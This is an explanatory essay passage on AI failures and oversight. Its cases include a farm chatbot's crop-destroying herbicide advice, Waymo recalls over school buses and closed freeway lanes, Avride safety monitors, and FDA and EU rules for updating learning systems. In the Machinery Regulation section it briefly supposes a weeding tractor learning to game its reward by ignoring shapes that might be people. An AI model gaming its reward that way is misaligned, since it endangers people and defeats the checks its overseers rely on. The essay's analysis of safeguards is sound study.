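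Waiting for a test can also cost a farmer money. The notes to a draft Chinese standard for spraying rice fields by drone, *《直播稻田杂草植保无人机飞防技术规程》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), point out that farmers have only a short time to apply herbicides, because the right moment depends on the weeds, the crop, the weather and soil moisture. In the table above, an imperfect test saves about 6,700 yuan, or 45 yuan per mu. A farmer who expects a day's delay to cost more than that should spray without testing, but a delay would rarely cost that much unless rain were on the way.

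The same notes recommend drones because they can treat large areas faster than a person with a backpack sprayer. But working slowly would have limited Wu's loss. If he had sprayed 10 mu a day by hand, he would have seen the first plants dying after 10 or 20 mu and could have stopped, losing 10,000 to 20,000 yuan.

A strip would miss some harms entirely:

- Fomesafen can stay in the soil and damage the next crop. 黑龙江省农业农村厅's *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, official advice from a province in north-eastern China, warns against planting maize, rice, potatoes, sunflowers and many other crops within a year of a high dose.
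- A mix that only weakens the plants may look harmless after a day and reduce the harvest months later.
- Spray can drift onto a neighbour's crop on a windy day, even if the test took place in still air.
- Residues in the harvested seed, or harm to the person mixing the chemicals, may be invisible in the field.

The strip also has to be treated the same way as the field will be. If a farmer tests each chemical separately, or applies the mix by hand at a weaker concentration, he or she may learn nothing about what the full mix will do when sprayed from a drone. Plants on one mu of the best soil may also survive a dose that kills plants elsewhere on the farm.

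### How farm-advice services limit errors

A general warning is the weakest protection. Wu's app had a line of small print at the top of the conversation asking users to verify its answers, but he had never noticed it. He told Litchi News that a caution in the answer itself would have prevented the loss. That might be true for him, but such a caution apparently failed to stop another user. In June 2026, a Chinese user asked Doubao to identify some mushrooms, ate them and suffered acute kidney failure. 星岛头条's *豆包错认鸡脾菇︱网民无视警告照食险送命* (2026) reports that a vice-president of Douyin Group, responding on behalf of the Doubao team, said the chatbot had identified an edible species but had also warned of a highly poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating wild mushrooms.

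Specialised services try to prevent the wrong answer instead. One method is to have the model find relevant passages in a library of vetted farming material and base its answer on them. Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, works this way. By 2024 it had answered over 300,000 questions from more than 15,000 farmers in four countries (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, *Farmer.Chat*, 2024). That is about 20 questions per farmer, so people clearly found it useful enough to return. But Wu also kept returning to his app for a year, and repeat use doesn't measure how often the advice was right.

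*RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy on farming questions. Further training on agricultural material raised accuracy by over 6 percentage points, and looking up relevant documents added another 5 points. Newer models know more to begin with, so the gains may now be different. Looking up documents can't help when none of them cover the farmer's crop, unless the service then declines to answer.

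For pesticides, a service can use a stricter check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Governments register each product for particular crops and doses. According to Kiến Thức's *Nghe theo AI, nông dân Trung Quốc mất trắng gần 10 hecta*, Green Shield, an open-source model that Nanjing Agricultural University and its partners released in May 2026, compares its recommendations with this register and a list of banned chemicals before it answers. If fomesafen isn't registered for sesame, the program can reject the plan. General chatbots need such a check. Arab48's *توصيات الذكاء الاصطناعي تتلف محاصيل أكثر من 100 دونم في الصين* (2026) reports that Cornell University has warned that some AI systems suggest products not registered for the crop.

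*作物藥害的發生與診斷* (蔣), a Taiwanese guide to crop damage from pesticides, describes registered products as quite safe if farmers keep to the registered crops and methods. It attributes most damage to human carelessness, including doses that are too high and chemicals that don't mix well. Checking advice against the register would catch a wrong crop or dose, but might miss that four products are harmful together when each is safe alone. Because so few herbicides suit sesame, the check would also leave many growers without one to use. They would have to hoe the weeds or accept a smaller harvest, but either would cost much less than losing the field.

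The remaining option is to refer the farmer to a person. Anhui, Wu's province, has a public telephone line, 12316, where specialists answer questions about pesticides and crop diseases. 百姓关注 reports that township technicians can also visit a field to look at the plants and soil, and that farmers can take difficult cases to a county plant-protection office. A technician in the field can notice things that a farmer wouldn't think to type into an app, such as a neighbour's beans downwind.

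Developers can find other faults before a full release by working with the people who will use the service. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue in *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter* that designing farm apps with farming communities makes them more reliable. A small pilot might reveal, for example, that farmers use a local name for a weed that the model confuses with another plant. The pilot could easily miss a dangerous answer about a rare crop, so the register check would still be necessary.

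### Where no adviser is available

According to Koo in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, the world has about 570 million small-scale farmers, and the public services that should advise them often lack staff and reach. Without a chatbot, many of these farmers would rely on their own guesses or the advice of whoever sells the pesticide, both of which also lead to crop damage.

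There is good evidence that advice by phone helps farmers on average. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) combined trials in sub-Saharan Africa and India and found that it raised yields by 4%. On a crop worth 1,000 yuan per mu, that is a gain of 40 yuan, so one destroyed mu cancels the gain on 25 others. Advice that ruined less than about 4% of the land would still be worth having on average. But the trials took place before today's chatbots, so they don't show how often generated advice ruins a crop, and an average can hide severe losses like Wu's.

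The argument from scarcity is weaker in Wu's case, because staff at the nearest pesticide shop knew that fomesafen would kill his sesame, and the province had a hotline. It is unclear whether he knew about the hotline, and a year of good answers from the chatbot had given him little reason to look for one.

A service could let the chatbot answer most questions and send only the dangerous ones to a person. If specialists spent ten minutes on each of Farmer.Chat's 300,000 questions, that would take 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 30 people. If one question in ten concerned pesticides and only those went to specialists, three people could answer them in a year.

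## Robotaxis and the limits on where they may drive

Robotaxi companies let a new driving system drive alone only in certain places and conditions, which together make up its operating domain. The leading American operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, Waymo has over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and sells about 500,000 rides a week.

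Waymo classes its cars as Level 4. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving and should be able to stop safely without human help, but only within a restricted area or set of conditions.

### How Waymo widened its operating domain

Waymo began testing driverless cars in Phoenix in 2017. A year later, California gave it the state's first permit to test without a safety driver, a person in the driver's seat who can take over. The permit covered a marked area and roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that driverless service for the public started in Phoenix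 in 2020.

Freeway service came much later. A car at 65 mph has about three and a half times as much energy as one at 35 mph, and stopping in its lane when in doubt is more dangerous on a freeway. Waymo first practised in a simulator. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company varied each scenario by changing the car's behaviour, other drivers' actions and the surroundings. The cars carried safety drivers when they first drove on real freeways. In 2024 employees in Phoenix began riding without a safety driver, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, and paying riders followed in November 2025.

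Robotaxis enter new cities in similar steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By November 2026, Waymo had started freeway service in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

A small rollout stage, like a small chatbot trial, can miss rare faults. In autumn 2026 Waymo recorded 11 cases of cars in closed freeway lanes in 40 days. At that rate, an employee trial with 1% as much freeway driving would have produced about one such case a year.

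### Limits that apply before a repair exists

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it away. Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall on 6 May. Such a recall is a formal notice that the company will correct a defect, and the cars can stay in service.

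Limiting where robotaxis may drive reduces how often they meet dangerous situations, but not how often they make mistakes in those situations. If weather controls kept the cars off nine in ten flooded roads, they would handle the tenth as badly as before. In May, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then paused its whole service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had expected to repair the software without interrupting service.

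Restricting where and when robotaxis drive works best when operators can identify the danger in advance from a map or forecast. They can keep the cars off freeways and usually out of the rain, but school buses are harder to avoid because they may stop on almost any residential street.

### School buses and a repair that fell short

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. As with the ChatGPT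 update, the fault came from combining parts that had seemed harmless separately.

Waymo put the release into most cars in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. The small first stage could easily have missed the fault. Austin's school district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in that city, in a letter published by NHTSA. If 5% of Waymo's cars in Austin had run the new release for four weeks, the expected number of violations would have been 0.3, with a 74% chance of seeing none.

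Waymo could in principle have gone back to the version from before August, which did not have the fault, but it would have lost the new release's improvements. Instead, it wrote a correction and sent it to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions. It mentions no interim limit, such as keeping cars off school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

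By late November the school district had counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo sent a reassuring letter on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the repair didn't work, because some cars didn't have it until 17 November. But NHTSA reported a year later that most of the incidents in its investigation had happened after that date, and opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate.

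Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week, enough to test the repair fairly quickly without data from other cities. By the rule of three, four weeks without a violation would show that the rate had at least halved, and 20 weeks would show that it had fallen by at least nine tenths. The repair corrected one reason for passing a bus, but a car can also pass because its software doesn't recognise the flashing lights or because a person gives it bad advice.

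### Freeway work zones and closed lanes

Waymo had more trouble with freeways. The dates up to June in the table below come from its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Those for the autumn come from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which describe a later filing, 26E086.

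| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software in all 3,871 affected cars, and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
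| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the domain to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed for construction |
| 10–11 November | Waymo adds further limits, and California bars it from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars |

The spring incidents had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the software didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, it either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update addressed both problems and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. The update had been in every car for three months when the October incidents began.

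The limit of 6 November failed within three days because it still allowed cars to reach an active closure. The change in the incident rate is hard to judge. Three cars entered the same work zone on the same day, which is closer to one test of the limit than to three, so the apparent rise from about 0.2 incidents a day (eight in 37 days) to one a day (three in three days) may overstate the change.

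A total freeway ban leaves no such gap, because a car kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

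Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the pause could change the routes, length and cost of rides. Waymo planned to continue freeway tests outside California with safety drivers. It has therefore returned freeway driving to an earlier stage, but still offers rides on city streets. Reverting to older software would not have helped, because the June filing covers versions from as early as 2022.

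### A police officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall for the same 4,488 cars, numbered 26E087, on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the incident that led to it. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the order to stop but did not keep following it while the officer was out of view.

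Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of what is probably the official report on this collision, gives the speed as 8 mph and records no injuries. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault, but police had noticed similar behaviour. A police official quoted by the Police Executive Research Forum said that Waymo cars in San Francisco had stopped for his motorcycle officers and then driven around them into the path of a motorcade.

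Waymo began sending out the repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. An interim limit would have been hard to design. A company can keep its cars away from parades and football matches, but officers also direct traffic after crashes and power failures, whose locations nobody can predict.

### The same fault in every car

Thousands of robotaxis run almost the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different moments. Suppose 100 cars pass a badly marked lane closure every night. If each human driver has an independent 1% chance of entering it, one car enters per night on average, and five or more enter on only about one night in 300. If the cars are instead robotaxis with identical software that all misread the markings on one night in 100, the average is still one car per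 night, but all 100 enter on the same night. The seven cars of 18 May and the three of 9 November fit this pattern.

One incident is therefore evidence about the whole fleet. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 based on a single incident. It reasoned that others were likely because Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week.

Repairs spread in the same way. When a manufacturer recalls ordinary cars for a mechanical defect, owners have to take them to a workshop, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars, so it could apply the flood limit to all of them in a day and the June work-zone repair in two weeks. But the August release that caused the school-bus fault had reached the cars the same way. Waymo therefore installs new versions gradually, which gives it a chance to catch a bad one but delays repairs. The school-bus repair took nearly two weeks to reach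 every car, and the repair for police hand signals took about seven.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, according to the company's safety page, as quoted by Engadget in June 2026. By November the company's figure was 95%, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Such comparisons divide crashes by miles driven and compare that rate with an estimate for human drivers in similar places. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

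A percentage like this is imprecise because it is based on few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had four. Waymo's long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten crashes. The true reduction could therefore be between 80% and 98%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

Waymo withdraws its cars from flooded streets, but the human average they are compared with includes people who drove through them. Unless that average is adjusted for weather and type of road, some of Waymo's apparent advantage comes from limits on where and when its cars drive rather than from better driving.

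The percentages come from Waymo, but an independent analysis partly supports them. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. Total crashes can rise while the rate falls if the fleet drives more. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far with a crash rate a quarter lower has three times as many crashes.

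Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. NHTSA reported that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week, it would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and the fleet has grown since NHTSA gave that figure.

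But one death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to 525 million. Deaths that other drivers cause count too, because the human average includes them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

Those miles were also driven by many versions of the software. The August 2025 release ran in most cars for about seven weeks, or some 14 million miles, before it was corrected. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates above about 18 times the human rate. Confidence in a new version therefore depends on assuming that it drives much like the old ones, which was not true in the case of the school-bus fault.

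The school-bus and closed-lane incidents don't appear in Waymo's crash figures, because none of them caused a collision. The company's good average is compatible with California's ban because the average comes mostly from ordinary streets, while a work zone has people on foot where the software predicts only cars. According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office has a similar view, that robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones.

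### Monitors in the driver's seat

A company can instead keep a person in the car. Avride, a smaller company that supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas, has a monitor in the driver's seat on every trip. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down for traffic ahead and struck stationary objects. A monitor was aboard in all 16 crashes. According to *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026), only one of the crash reports mentions a monitor trying to intervene.

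The monitors may still have been useful. Every Avride trip has one, so every crash happens with one aboard, and crash reports don't include the crashes that monitors prevented. If monitors caught 90% of dangerous errors, they would have prevented 144 crashes besides the 16 that happened, but if they caught half, they would have prevented only 16. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how often monitors took control and what would have happened if they hadn't.

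Some of the errors left the monitor very little time to react. Traffic lanes are about 3.6 metres wide and cars about 1.9, so two cars side by side in adjacent lanes are about 1.7 metres apart. If one swerves towards the other at 2 metres per second, they touch in less than a second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and react can't prevent this, however attentive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), on Avride's August 2026 recall of 223 cars, acknowledges that some sideways movements gave monitors too little time. It also says that the software could make these movements with high confidence, so alerting the monitor when the software is uncertain would not have helped.

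An obstacle ahead gives more warning, but the monitor has to decide whether the software is about to brake. At 40 mph a car covers about 27 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs another 23 metres to brake hard to a stop, so the monitor must start reacting at least 50 metres away. If the software normally starts braking at 45 metres, a monitor who waits to see whether it brakes will react too late. One who takes over earlier will interrupt many trips that would have gone well.

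Monitors find it harder to stay attentive as the software improves. If a car averages 20 mph and needs help once in 500 miles, the monitor has to act about once every 25 hours. If it needs help once in 10,000 miles, the monitor has to act about once every 500 hours, or once in three months of full-time work. Monitors are therefore most useful in the early stages, when errors are frequent enough to keep them alert.

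Avride says that between January and April 2026 it corrected the sideways movements with software updates that stop lane changes when the system identifies a possible conflict. It later began adding a collision warning for the human monitor. Stopping the lane changes probably helps more, because it doesn't depend on a person's reaction time.

### Help from a distance

Waymo's driverless cars can send questions to remote workers. These workers resemble the mentor in the proofs about asking for help, except that a real mentor can be wrong or busy. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, a worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers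 also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. But the Waymo had stopped correctly, and would probably have stayed there without the worker's answer.

Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars should have treated each dark light as a stop sign, but many stopped and waited for help from staff who were already overloaded. GSMinfo reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

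Simple arithmetic explains the shortage. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About eight workers are busy at any time. If dark traffic lights cause every car to send ten requests an hour, the company suddenly needs 83 workers. Stopping is tolerable when one car needs help, but hundreds of stopped cars block the streets that emergency crews need. That evening, the only quick way to reduce the number of requests was to withdraw the cars, and Waymo suspended its San Francisco service after the mayor demanded it.

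## Rules for products that change after approval

Waymo can send new software to its cars without the federal vehicle regulator's prior approval, but medical device makers in the United States usually need approval before they update theirs. An approval rests on tests of one version, and every update produces one that those tests didn't cover. A system that learns in use creates new versions all the time. The Oralytics algorithm, for example, updated its policy every Sunday. If a regulator had needed three months to review each version, a dozen newer ones would have existed by the time it approved the first.

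Under American and European law, the assessment of a product can also cover changes that its maker plans to make later. This is a compromise between allowing only frozen models and letting makers change their products freely. A frozen model keeps its faults until a reviewed update replaces it, while unrestricted changes would soon make the original tests nearly meaningless.

### Change plans for medical devices

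The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a maker changes a device already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for AI devices, the predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress authorised such plans. The FDA's current advice to makers is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

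In *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, Vecchione lists the three parts of a plan: the changes the maker intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can make those changes without new submissions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need a new submission.

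Suppose a program finds 90% of strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, but not extend it to tumours. Before each release, the new version would have to find the stroke in at least 360 of 400 stroke patients whose scans the maker had kept out of training. A version trained for new scanners might do worse on old ones, so the maker would also check the results for each type of scanner and keep the previous version ready in case it needed to switch back.

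Some worse versions would still pass this test. A version that really finds only 88% of strokes has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trained ten such versions and tested each on 400 fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be 73%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires the maker to report the failures too.

It also matters which earlier version each update is compared with. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 80% and still comply with the plan. If the maker has to compare every version with the one the FDA authorised, the rate can't fall below 89%, unless the tests are wrong.

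Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers checked each plan for the three parts above and for a plan to notify users, and 72% reported all four. Some of the 43 devices may not learn in use, because a plan can also cover updates that engineers train and release by hand, and Eglovitch doesn't say how many of the devices change automatically.

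### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include software that evaluates job candidates and some AI in medical devices, both of which CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses as case studies. Before selling such a system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", it needs a new assessment.

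Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the maker planned them in advance and included them in the first assessment and its technical documents. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, contrasts these planned changes with a change of intended purpose, which legally makes the product a new system.

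The AI Act's exception resembles the FDA's change plan, but the FDA reviews every plan itself. Under the Act, the maker of hiring software carries out its own conformity assessment, so it also judges its own list of permitted changes.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of systems that keep learning to remove the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from, or reduce it as far as possible. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this requirement.

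Suppose a hiring program recommends applicants from a certain college only while at least 70% of the people hired from there have done well, and that the true rate is 75%. After ten hires, there is a 22% chance that six or fewer have done well. If that happens, the program stops recommending applicants from that college, gets no more results about them and never corrects its estimate. An employer could break this loop by interviewing a small random share of the applicants the program rejects.

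Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Makers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, to the authorities. These duties matter most for a system that keeps learning, because the first assessment can't show what the system will have learned a year later.

Almost none of this has any practical effect yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the European Union's main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

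| Date | What applies or falls due under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

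Articles 43 and 72 are outside the postponed sections. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

Except for systems for public authorities, a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. This avoids disruption but gives the maker a reason not to improve an old design. For a system that learns in use, it is unclear how much learning would count as a significant change in design.

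### A driverless tractor under the Machinery Regulation

Farm machines come under another law, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes tractors that fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, but not the machinery mounted on them. EUR-Lex's *Safe agricultural and forestry vehicles* defines a tractor partly as a vehicle that can travel faster than 6 km/h. If a driverless tractor meets that definition, the Machinery Regulation may cover only its sprayer or weeder. If it can't go that fast, the Regulation would cover the whole machine.

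Suppose a driverless tractor with a top speed of 5 km/h weeds a field of sugar beet. One learned program plans its route, and another detects people and stops the tractor. The Regulation sets several limits:

- The tractor must stay within its defined task and movement space. It may learn a better order for the rows, but not a short cut along a public footpath.
- Neither the tractor nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the tractor is learning. If the reward is hectares weeded per hour, the system might learn to save time by ignoring shapes that could be either tall weeds or people. The maker has to prevent this.
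- The tractor must work inside an enclosed zone with a protected boundary, or detect people, domestic animals and dangerous obstacles, or both.
- Where a remote supervisor is necessary, that person may only start or stop the tractor or move it to safety. The tractor must not run while the supervisory function is off.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The maker also has to enable a log of safety software versions, kept for five years, and a record of data on the software's safety decisions, kept for one year. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the farm-machinery industry group CEMA, the system has to store data for every such decision. A detector that checks for people ten times a second would make 72 million decisions in 2,000 hours of work. Authorities can use the records only to check compliance, and only after a reasoned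 request, so the records are more useful for explaining an accident than for preventing the first one.

These rules protect people much more than crops. The Regulation's safety requirements define a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health. If the weeder learned to pull up sugar beet, the farmer could lose the harvest without there being a hazard under this definition.

An outside body must assess the riskiest categories of machinery. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six such categories, including safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". On our tractor, this requirement could apply to the person detector but not to the route planner, as long as the planner has no safety function.

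Such an assessment has limits too. If the assessor puts a dummy in front of the tractor 300 times and the tractor always stops, the detector could still miss up to 1% of people, by the rule of three. If 1,000 tractors each met a person ten times a year, a 1% miss rate would mean 100 misses a year.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The obvious reading is a system that keeps learning after sale. Under that reading, a maker could avoid the compulsory outside assessment by freezing the detector. Intertek (2025), a certification firm, argues that the term also covers frozen models, because their behaviour was learned. Intertek has a commercial interest in this broader reading, which would create more work for certifiers. But a frozen detector can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, so there is a good safety reason for testing it.

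The European Commission is writing a guide that could help, though it won't be legally binding. As of 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the Regulation applies, the Commission had published only four chapters, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The explanations of AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

The July 2026 amendments also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a maker should therefore need one assessment for a machine and its AI instead of two. The Commission has to add matching requirements, including those on feedback loops and monitoring after sale, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A tractor maker could sell machines for about 18 months before the new requirements apply.

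### Slow reviews and makers' own tests

The main objection to reviewing every change is that a product with a known fault stays in use during the review. Suppose hospitals use the imaginary stroke program on 500 stroke patients a month, and a fault makes it miss ten strokes a month. If the maker has a corrected version but review takes five months, the program misses 50 more strokes. With a change plan and two weeks of testing, it misses about five.

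A review is worth the wait only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose the corrected version has a 10% chance of containing a new fault that would cause 100 missed strokes before anyone noticed, and a review would catch half of such faults. On average, the review would prevent five missed strokes, while the longer wait would cause 45. The review would be worth the wait for an update that only made the program faster, because patients would lose little from the delay.

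But a change plan helps only if the maker foresaw the type of correction the product would need. Makers did not expect many of the faults in the earlier cases, such as the one in a software release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses. A plan could allow general retraining, but the broader the plan, the less the regulator knows about what it is approving.

The opposite objection is that advance permission relies on the maker's own tests. Waymo released its school-bus fix without prior approval, and most of the incidents in the federal investigation happened afterwards. A maker also has a financial reason to read doubtful results in its own favour.

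The maker has to state its tests and pass marks in advance, so it can't choose a convenient test after seeing the results. This protection depends on someone else checking the plan. The FDA does so in its review, and an outside assessor does so under the Machinery Regulation. A maker of hiring software that assesses itself under the AI Act has much more freedom, and monitoring after sale may be the first real test of its judgement.

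### What is known about the effect on harm

A search found no study of whether any of these rules reduce harm. The closest evidence concerns FDA-cleared AI devices in general. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites a review of 691 such devices, of which makers recalled 5.8%, mostly because of software defects. Fewer than 1% of the devices had reported results for patients' health. Without such results, researchers can't count how many patients the faulty devices harmed.

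There are also too few change plans for a useful comparison. At a recall rate of 5.8%, 43 devices would have two or three recalls on average and an 8% chance of none, so even a record of no recalls would be weak evidence that the plans work. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, because a maker that monitors its device closely may find and report more faults than a careless one.

The researchers behind the count of 43 say makers may be missing a chance to improve devices by using so few change plans, and suspect that unidentified barriers are holding them back. Some makers may also have no changes planned. To find out whether the plans help patients, researchers would need to compare similar devices with and without them, measuring how long known faults went unfixed and how many new ones the updates introduced.

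The relevant European rules have not yet taken effect. The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the Machinery Regulation by 20 July 2028. By then, a driverless tractor that goes on sale when the Regulation takes effect will have worked one full growing season and part of another.
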